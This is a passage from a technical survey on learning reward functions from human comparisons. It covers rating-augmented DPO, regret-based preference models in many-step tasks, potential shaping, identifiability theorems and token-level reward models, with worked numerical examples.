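Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer's reward exceeds the first threshold 84.1% of the time and the second 50% of the time, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so its average reward and standard deviation are both 1. If it exceeds the first threshold only 69.1% of the time, the average reward is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

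Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which people or language-model judges disagreed about the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with threshold labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences.

| Training data | Method | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Bradley-Terry | 71.7 | 59.3 |
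| MultiPref | Two thresholds | 80.4 | 58.2 |
| HelpSteer3 | Bradley-Terry | 79.4 | 60.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | Two thresholds | 83.8 | 61.4 |

Fixing the level cannot explain the large gains on RewardBench, because a shift that depends only on the prompt does not affect accuracy. The labels also add information about quality from a strong language model, which may account for much of the improvement. Plain Gaussian models, which had no such labels, performed about as well as Bradley-Terry. A fairer test of the two thresholds would give a Bradley-Terry model the same labels.

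Policies trained with the new reward models performed well throughout training, while those trained with a plain Gaussian model soon got worse because they exploited its errors. Fang and colleagues report little loss of accuracy with only half of the threshold labels, and needing fewer labels would make human labelling cheaper.

The theorem requires the probability that an answer exceeds each threshold, but in the experiments a language-model judge or another reward model gave each answer one fixed label per threshold. In one version, the labels came from a Skywork reward model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists Skywork's models among those that use the Bradley-Terry loss. Fang and colleagues subtracted one average from all of the model's scores, which cannot correct score levels that differ between prompts. The labels may therefore depend on levels that comparisons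 never determined.

#### Ratings and DPO

Ratings out of five can determine the level if raters use the scale consistently. When some raters are more generous than others, as in the study of aesthetic judgments described earlier, a prompt can seem better only because a generous rater scored its answers. Assigning raters to prompts at random prevents systematic bias, and having several raters score each prompt's answers reduces the remaining error.

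Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add ratings to DPO but use only the difference between the ratings in each pair. Ratings of 5 and 4 therefore have the same effect as ratings of 2 and 1, and the level stays free. One of their methods, ML-RDPO, minimises

$$-\log \sigma(d) + \frac{(g - d)^2}{2V}$$

for each pair, where $d$ is the gap between the two implicit rewards, $g$ is the rating gap and $V$ is the variance of the noise in the rating gaps. It assumes that this noise is Gaussian and independent of the noise in the choices. Another method, RDPO, makes no such assumption about the noise but needs a rating gap for every pair. It subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from $d$ inside the usual DPO loss, so the policy has to separate the answers more when their ratings differ more.

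Rating gaps help most when the true reward gap is large, because the better answer then wins almost every comparison and the comparisons give little information about the gap's size. Estimating a true gap of 6 with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 40,500 comparisons, but only 100 rating gaps if those have a standard deviation of 1 around the true gap. Viano and colleagues prove that, with accurate ratings, their methods avoid an error term that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. That term appears in known guarantees for methods that use only comparisons. ML-RDPO also gives a finite best gap for a pair that people have judged only once, which plain DPO does not. With $g = 1$ and $V = 1$, that gap is about 1.23.

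In tests with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting models on two automated benchmarks. ML-RDPO came second, ahead of DPO and a method that uses only ratings.

Viano and colleagues motivate their work by noting that comparisons can't distinguish two good answers, which a policy should imitate, from two bad ones. Neither rating gaps nor absolute ratings alone are enough to decide whether to imitate an answer. Under the standard training objective, the best policy makes an answer more probable than the reference policy does only if the answer's reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends on all the answers the reference policy might write. In the example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, this value is 1.027, so B, with a reward of 1, should become slightly less probable. If all three rewards were 10 points higher, B would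 be an excellent answer but should still become slightly less probable. A developer therefore also needs ratings of other answers that the reference policy writes to the same prompt.

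## Learning rewards for tasks with many steps

A prompt-only shift does no harm in standard policy training because every answer to a prompt receives it once. In a task with many steps, each step can have its own reward, and the agent tries to maximise the total. A constant added to every step's reward adds up over the steps, so it favours longer behaviour if it is positive and shorter behaviour if it is negative. If people only compare stretches of behaviour with equal numbers of steps, we cannot infer this constant from their choices.

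### When the agent chooses how long to go on

At each step, an agent in a *state* $s$ takes an *action* $a$ and moves to a state $s'$. This *transition* gives the agent a reward $r(s,a,s')$. A *terminal state* ends the task, and no reward follows it. A *segment* $h$ is a run of $|h|$ consecutive transitions, and $G(h)$ is the sum of their rewards.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the usual model of such comparisons the *partial return* model. It is the Bradley-Terry model with sums in place of single rewards:

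$$P(h_1 \succ h_2) = \sigma\big(G(h_1) - G(h_2)\big)$$

Adding $c$ to the reward of every transition adds $c\,|h|$ to the total reward of a segment $h$ with $|h|$ transitions. The difference between two segments' totals therefore changes by $c\,(|h_1| - |h_2|)$, which is zero when the segments are equally long.

Suppose every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal.

| Behaviour | Steps | Total at −1 per step | Total at +1 per step |
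|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Wander, then reach the goal | 10 | −10 | 10 |

Adding 2 to every step makes wandering better than the direct route, and never reaching the goal better still. However, the direct route and the first three steps of wandering still have equal totals, −3 each before the change and 3 each after it, so the model predicts that people choose each half the time under either reward function. A single pair of different lengths would reveal the change. For example, the predicted chance that people prefer the direct route to the full ten-step wander falls from 99.9% to 0.1%.

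Adding a negative constant can also change which behavior is best. Suppose an agent can reach a destination in ten steps, with nine steps at −1 and a final reward of 50, or fail on the first step with a reward of −50. The totals are 41 and −50. Subtracting 12 from the reward at every step changes them to −79 and −62, so the agent now does best to fail immediately.

The constant is harmless if all possible runs from a given state have the same length, because it then adds the same amount to each. Knox and colleagues note that researchers often ensure this by making every episode last a fixed number of steps. They also mention normalising rewards and penalising large ones. They note that papers using these methods do not discuss the assumptions behind the resulting reward level.

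Setting the average reward to zero can reverse a task by turning a penalty for each step into a reward. If a dataset contains 99 ordinary steps at −1 and one failure at −50, the average is −1.49. After centring, an ordinary step earns 0.49, so an agent can keep collecting reward indefinitely without doing anything useful. Centring is harmless when rewards are given to whole answers, because it adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt.

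#### Two other limits of summed rewards

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if any reward function that perfectly fits unlimited comparisons has the same optimal policies as the true one. This is a weaker requirement than recovering the true reward function. The partial return model is not identifiable in tasks of variable length, for the reason above, and they prove that it can also be unidentifiable in two other situations.

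One is choice without noise. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky action earns either 11 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average. If the prize were 9, the safe action would be better, but people who always choose the larger total would rank the three outcomes in the same order, so their choices can't show which action is better. In simulated tasks of this kind, the partial return model failed when the stakes were large, even with noisy choices. With a prize of 1,000 and a loss of 50, it failed on all ten tasks, presumably because people would almost never choose the smaller total.

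The other concerns the *discount factor* $\gamma$, the number by which the agent multiplies a reward's value for each step it has to wait. One-step segments involve no waiting, so we cannot learn $\gamma$ by comparing them, even though changing $\gamma$ can change the best policy.

### What happened in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested these ideas in a game where a van crosses a grid. Most moves have a reward of -1. Reaching the destination gives 50, hitting a sheep gives -50, and either one ends the game. They taught people the rewards as sums of money and then asked them to compare three-move segments. After removing careless participants, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

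In the first 1,437 comparisons they collected, the two segments in each pair had the same number of moves before the end of the game. A policy trained on these comparisons with the partial return model scored −12.7, on a scale where random moves score 0 and perfect play scores 1.

Their remedy is to treat the time after the game ends as a state that always earns zero, and to include segments that end early. Suppose one segment enters the destination on its third move, for a total of 48. Another enters it on its first move and spends the remaining two steps in the finished state, for a total of 50. Both count as three steps, but adding 2 to the reward for every real move changes the totals to 54 and 52. The chance that people prefer the quicker segment would fall from 88.1% to 11.9%.

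With these segments in the data, the partial return model produced near-optimal policies when the training set was large enough. Removing only the pairs with early endings returned the score to −12.7. This is unusually direct evidence that an undetermined constant can ruin a learned policy, although it comes from one small game. With simulated choices on 100 random grids, the model also did worse without early endings.

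Knox and colleagues call their remedy imperfect. It assumes that people assign zero value to the time after an ending, but a driver who finishes early may be free to make another delivery. People may then prefer quick endings more strongly than the rewards within the game imply, and the learned penalty for each step will be too large.

### Judging decisions instead of totals

A segment's summed reward also leaves out what happens after the segment ends. Knox and colleagues describe one segment in which a car speeds towards a wall and another in which a car scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The first has the higher sum because the crash hasn't happened yet, though most people would presumably prefer the second.

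They propose that people respond to *regret*, the amount of future reward that a segment's decisions throw away. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected total that an agent can earn from state $s$ onwards. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment from $s_0$ to $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret}(h) = V^*(s_0) - \big(G(h) + V^*(s_n)\big)$$

and the probability of choosing $h_1$ over $h_2$ is $\sigma\big(\text{regret}(h_2) - \text{regret}(h_1)\big)$.

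Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and receives a reward of −1 per step, so $V^*(s_0) = -5$. Two steps towards the goal have a return of −2 and leave the agent three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the opposite direction have the same return but leave it seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial return model predicts an even split between these segments, while the regret model predicts that 98.2% of choices favour moving towards the goal.

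When outcomes are uncertain, the model uses each action's expected consequences instead of its actual ones, so buying a losing lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a winning one.

#### Why regret exposes the constant

The proof that regret comparisons identify the optimal policies starts from the fact that a segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise. People therefore choose an optimal segment over a suboptimal one more than half the time, so unlimited comparisons of all segments of a given length reveal which ones are optimal. Together, those segments contain every optimal action in every state, so they determine the set of optimal policies. The proof does not assume a particular noise curve, and it holds even if people never make mistakes.

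Adding 2 to the reward at each step in the goal example makes staying away from the goal the best policy, so entering the goal becomes the mistake. This would change choices based on regret, even between segments of equal length.

#### Whether people choose this way

The regret model assumes that choices follow the logistic curve, that people can recognise optimal behaviour, and that they prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes. Knox and colleagues expect people to fail to recognise optimal behaviour more often where they have less expertise. They made their delivery game hard enough that participants could not easily work out the best route.

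Regret still predicted the choices better. Its average log loss on unseen comparisons was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. A more flexible model, which weighted the start value, the sum of rewards and the end value separately, reached 0.55. With the weight on the sum set to 1, the end value had a weight of 0.94 and the start value had a weight of −0.53, whereas the regret model requires 1 and −1. So people gave the value of a segment's end point nearly as much weight as the regret model does, but gave the value of its starting point only about half as much.

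The regret model also learned better policies. On the first 1,437 comparisons, it scored 0.999 and the partial return model scored −12.7, a difference mostly due to the missing constant. With early endings included, both models reached near-optimal play on large training sets, but the regret model did so more often on small ones. It also did better on the simulated grids. With 30 comparisons, the regret model reached near-optimal play on 83 of 100 grids and the partial return model on 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91.

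However, when Knox and colleagues used the learned rewards on 100 new grids, they found no statistically significant advantage for regret at any training set size. In simulations, a mismatch between the model used for learning and the model that generated the choices hurt learning with regret more than learning with partial return, so wrongly assuming regret may be the worse mistake. Learning with regret also requires estimating $V^*$ again whenever the candidate reward changes. They made this practical by working out in advance how a set of policies behaves, which would be harder in a large task. The participants also knew the intended rewards, so the experiment is weaker evidence about people expressing their own preferences.

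The regret and partial return models give identical probabilities for ordinary comparisons of two complete answers to the same prompt. Both answers start in the same state, so the start values cancel. Both end in terminal states, so the end values are zero. Adding a token also leads to only one possible next state, so chance doesn't affect the result.

### Potential shaping

The harmless changes in a many-step task have a definite form. Choose a number $\Phi(s)$ for every state, called its *potential*, with $\Phi = 0$ at every terminal state. *Potential shaping* changes the reward to

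$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each transition gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. In a run of many steps the intermediate potentials cancel, so that for a segment of $n$ steps

$$G'(h) = G(h) + \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where $G$ now discounts later rewards. If the run reaches a terminal state, the middle term is zero. If it never ends and $\gamma < 1$, that term shrinks to zero. Either way, a whole run changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where it began. Potential shaping therefore cannot change which policy is best, just as a prompt-only shift cannot.

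In the example with a goal three steps away and no discounting, let the potential of a state be minus its distance from the goal. A step towards the goal now earns 0 instead of −1, and a step away earns −2. The direct route totals 0 and the ten-step wander totals −7. Both totals are 3 higher than before, so the gap between them is still 7.

Potential shaping does not change regret comparisons, because it adds $-\Phi(s)$ both to the value of a state and to the value of every action in it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if we know how much worse each action is than the best one, we know the reward up to potential shaping and one other kind of change, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Neither change affects which policies are optimal in the same task, which is why Knox and colleagues can identify the optimal policies without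 identifying the reward.

### What comparisons of runs can determine

Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited comparisons leave undetermined about the reward function in tasks with discounting. They distinguish *fragments*, which can start anywhere and have any finite length, from whole runs, which begin in one of the task's starting states. The table gives their Theorems 3.8 to 3.12 in order. In every row, the reward for transitions that can never occur is also undetermined. For whole runs, so is the reward for transitions that no run can reach.

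| People compare | Choices | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Bradley-Terry noise | Nothing else |
| Whole runs | Bradley-Terry noise | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Fragments | No noise | At least the scale; at most any change that keeps the order and sign of step rewards |
| Whole runs | No noise | At least the scale and the same potential shaping, possibly more |
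| Lotteries over whole runs | No noise, by average total | The scale and the same potential shaping |

In these results, the potential must be the same at every starting state because people may compare runs that began in different states. If people only compared runs with the same starting state, the potential could differ from one starting state to another. This difference would be the many-step version of a prompt-only shift, with the prompt as the starting state.

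For fragments without noise, the answer depends on the task. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent can repeat either of two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1.9. Taking the first action twice earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so people are indifferent between this and taking the second action once. Only scaling both rewards by the same factor preserves that tie. But if a task has one rewarding step followed by endless steps worth zero, any positive reward for that step gives the same choices.

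In a lottery comparison, a person chooses between probability distributions over runs. If they choose between a certain 0 and an even chance of the prize or −10, their choice shows whether the prize exceeds 10. Noiseless comparisons of single outcomes cannot show this.

#### Why Knox and Skalse reach different answers

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible step (Theorem 3.8). Knox and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of segments can leave a harmful constant undetermined. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they allow different comparisons.

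In Skalse and colleagues' proof, a person compares a one-step fragment with an empty one. The empty fragment has a sum of zero, so if the step has reward $r$ and the noise has its usual scale, the person prefers the step with probability $\sigma(r)$, and the log-odds equal $r$. People would choose a step worth −1 over nothing 26.9% of the time, and a step worth 1 over nothing 73.1% of the time. Knox and colleagues require both segments to have the same number of steps, which rules out this comparison.

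Whole runs can also differ in length before they reach a terminal state, so Theorem 3.9 does not leave the harmful constant undetermined either. Knox and colleagues observe that the assumption behind their remedy, that all rewards after a run ends are zero, already appeared in an earlier version of Skalse and colleagues' analysis. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on fragment length to future work.

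The theorem does not cover how a developer should ask the empty-fragment question. A person shown a single move of the van and a blank screen may not treat the blank screen as worth zero. Asking people to compare two realistic runs of different lengths seems more natural, although their answers still depend on how they value the time that the shorter run saves.

### When a constant is itself potential shaping

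In an endless task with discounting, adding the same constant to every step is a case of potential shaping. Give every state the same potential $\Phi$. Each transition then gains

$$\gamma\,\Phi - \Phi = -(1-\gamma)\,\Phi$$

Setting this equal to $c$ and solving gives

$$\Phi = -\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With $c = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the potential is −20 in every state. Every endless run gains 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, so the order of the runs stays the same.

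This argument fails when there are terminal states, because their potential must be zero. The step into a terminal state would have to gain $-\Phi = c/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 in the example, instead of 2. The extra 18 would make up for all the later bonuses the agent loses by stopping.

| Run | At −1 per step | Plus 2 on every step | Plus 2 on every step, 20 on the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in 3 steps | −2.71 | 2.71 | 17.29 |
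| Goal in 10 steps | −6.51 | 6.51 | 13.49 |

The third column reverses the order. The last column adds exactly 20 to both runs and keeps it.

When the number of steps is fixed, the constant is harmless even without discounting. If the state includes the number of remaining steps, $m$, the potential $-cm$ rises by $c$ at every step and is zero at the end.

### Token rewards in text

Writing text can also be treated as a task with many steps. The state is the prompt together with the tokens so far, each new token is an action, and an end-of-answer marker leads to a terminal state. A reward model that gives one score to a whole answer treats the answer as a single action. The earlier sections cover this case, in which the only shifts that comparisons cannot detect are those that depend on the prompt alone.

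Comparing complete answers of different lengths can detect a bonus for every token, as it did the bonus per word in the earlier example. But if a developer cuts all text into 128-token passages before asking people to compare them, and fits a reward to each token, the comparisons cannot determine a constant added to every token's reward. A policy trained on the sum of those rewards could then ramble or stop too soon.

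#### DPO token by token

*From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea behind DPO to each token. Let $V(s)$ now be the highest expected reward minus KL penalty that a policy can earn from state $s$, with $V = 0$ once the answer has ended. Choosing the next token is then like choosing an answer to a prompt, with $r(s,a) + V(s')$ as the reward for token $a$ and $V(s)$ as the normalising term. The rearranged formula for the best policy becomes

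$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

This is the token's reward after potential shaping with $V$ as the potential. Summing it over the tokens of an answer cancels every value of $V$ except the first, which leaves the answer's total reward minus $V$ at the prompt. $V$ at the prompt is the $\beta \log Z(x)$ in the whole-answer formula.

In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, with $\beta = 1$. Suppose A and B each consist of "Yes" followed by one more token, C is the single token "No", and we ignore the end marker.

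| Token | Reference probability | Best probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.821 | 0.496 |
| A's second token | 0.4 | 0.644 | 0.477 |
| B's second token | 0.6 | 0.356 | −0.523 |
| "No" | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.027 |

The two log ratios for A add up to 0.973, which is the implicit reward DPO gives the whole answer. If all the reward comes at the end, "Yes" gets no reward itself, but its log ratio is positive because it leads to better answers than "No" does.

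The same policy would be best if "Yes" earned 1, A's second token earned 1, and B's second token earned 0. The totals are still 2, 1 and 0, so comparisons of complete answers cannot distinguish between the two ways of assigning rewards to tokens. DPO's log ratios show which tokens the trained policy favours and by how much, but not which individual tokens people would reward.

#### Scores in the middle of an answer

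An ordinary reward model produces a number after every token, but the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the last one. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested the earlier numbers by using them to pick the better of two answers from only the first half of each. Plain Bradley-Terry models were right between 48% and 60% of the time, which is little better than guessing. Comparisons don't directly constrain the earlier numbers, so these can become meaningful only through parameters shared with the final output.

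Nikulkov's remedy adds two penalties to the usual loss. Let $r_k$ be the output after $k$ tokens and $r_K$ the final score. The penalties are the sums of

$$(r_k - r_K)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (r_k - r_{k+1})^2$$

over the positions in each answer. Training treats the second term in each bracket as fixed, so the penalties pull earlier outputs towards later ones and not the reverse. An average minimises squared error, so the ideal output after part of an answer is the average final score of answers that begin that way.

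In the example, if the training answers follow the reference probabilities, the ideal output after "Yes" is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. The corresponding $V$ in the DPO formula is 1.523. It is higher because it is the expected reward, minus the KL penalty, when the best policy writes the rest of the answer.

The table gives percent accuracy on whole answers and on first halves of answers for three sizes of Qwen3 model. The DPO-style models score text by its log ratios, so their loss involves every token.

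| Parameters | Plain: whole, half | DPO-style: whole, half | With penalties: whole, half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 83.9, 48.0 | 78.2, 73.6 | 84.2, 63.5 |
| 8 billion | 90.3, 52.0 | 83.0, 77.8 | 90.4, 74.3 |
| 32 billion | 93.5, 60.1 | 82.6, 78.3 | 93.6, 88.9 |

The penalties greatly improved the largest model's intermediate scores without reducing its accuracy on whole answers. DPO-style scores were better on half answers from the two smaller models but worse on whole answers at every size.

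The scores can also help locate mistakes. When an answer listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the penalised model's score fell sharply at the wrong number. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter version scored 44.9, against 43.2 for the best comparable method without step labels. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 78.3, so intermediate scores learned from whole answers are a weak substitute for judging the steps directly. Nikulkov reports that the outputs only approximate the ideal averages, and those averages depend on who writes the rest of the answer.

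The penalties do not determine the level, because adding 10 to every output for a prompt leaves all the differences in the loss unchanged. Nikulkov measures each token's contribution as the change in score when the token appears, with the score of an empty answer set to zero. In the example, the first token, "Yes", contributes 1.4 and A's second token contributes 0.6. After a shift of 10, "Yes" contributes 11.4 and the second token still contributes 0.6. A developer can therefore compare the contributions of later tokens, but the first token's contribution includes the undetermined level.

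Using these contributions as token rewards in reinforcement learning leaves the best policy the same as with one reward at the end, because they add up to the final score. If we added up the raw intermediate scores instead, a level of 10 would give about 1,000 extra points to an answer of 100 tokens and 1,500 to one of 150, so the policy would learn to write longer answers whether or not people preferred them.
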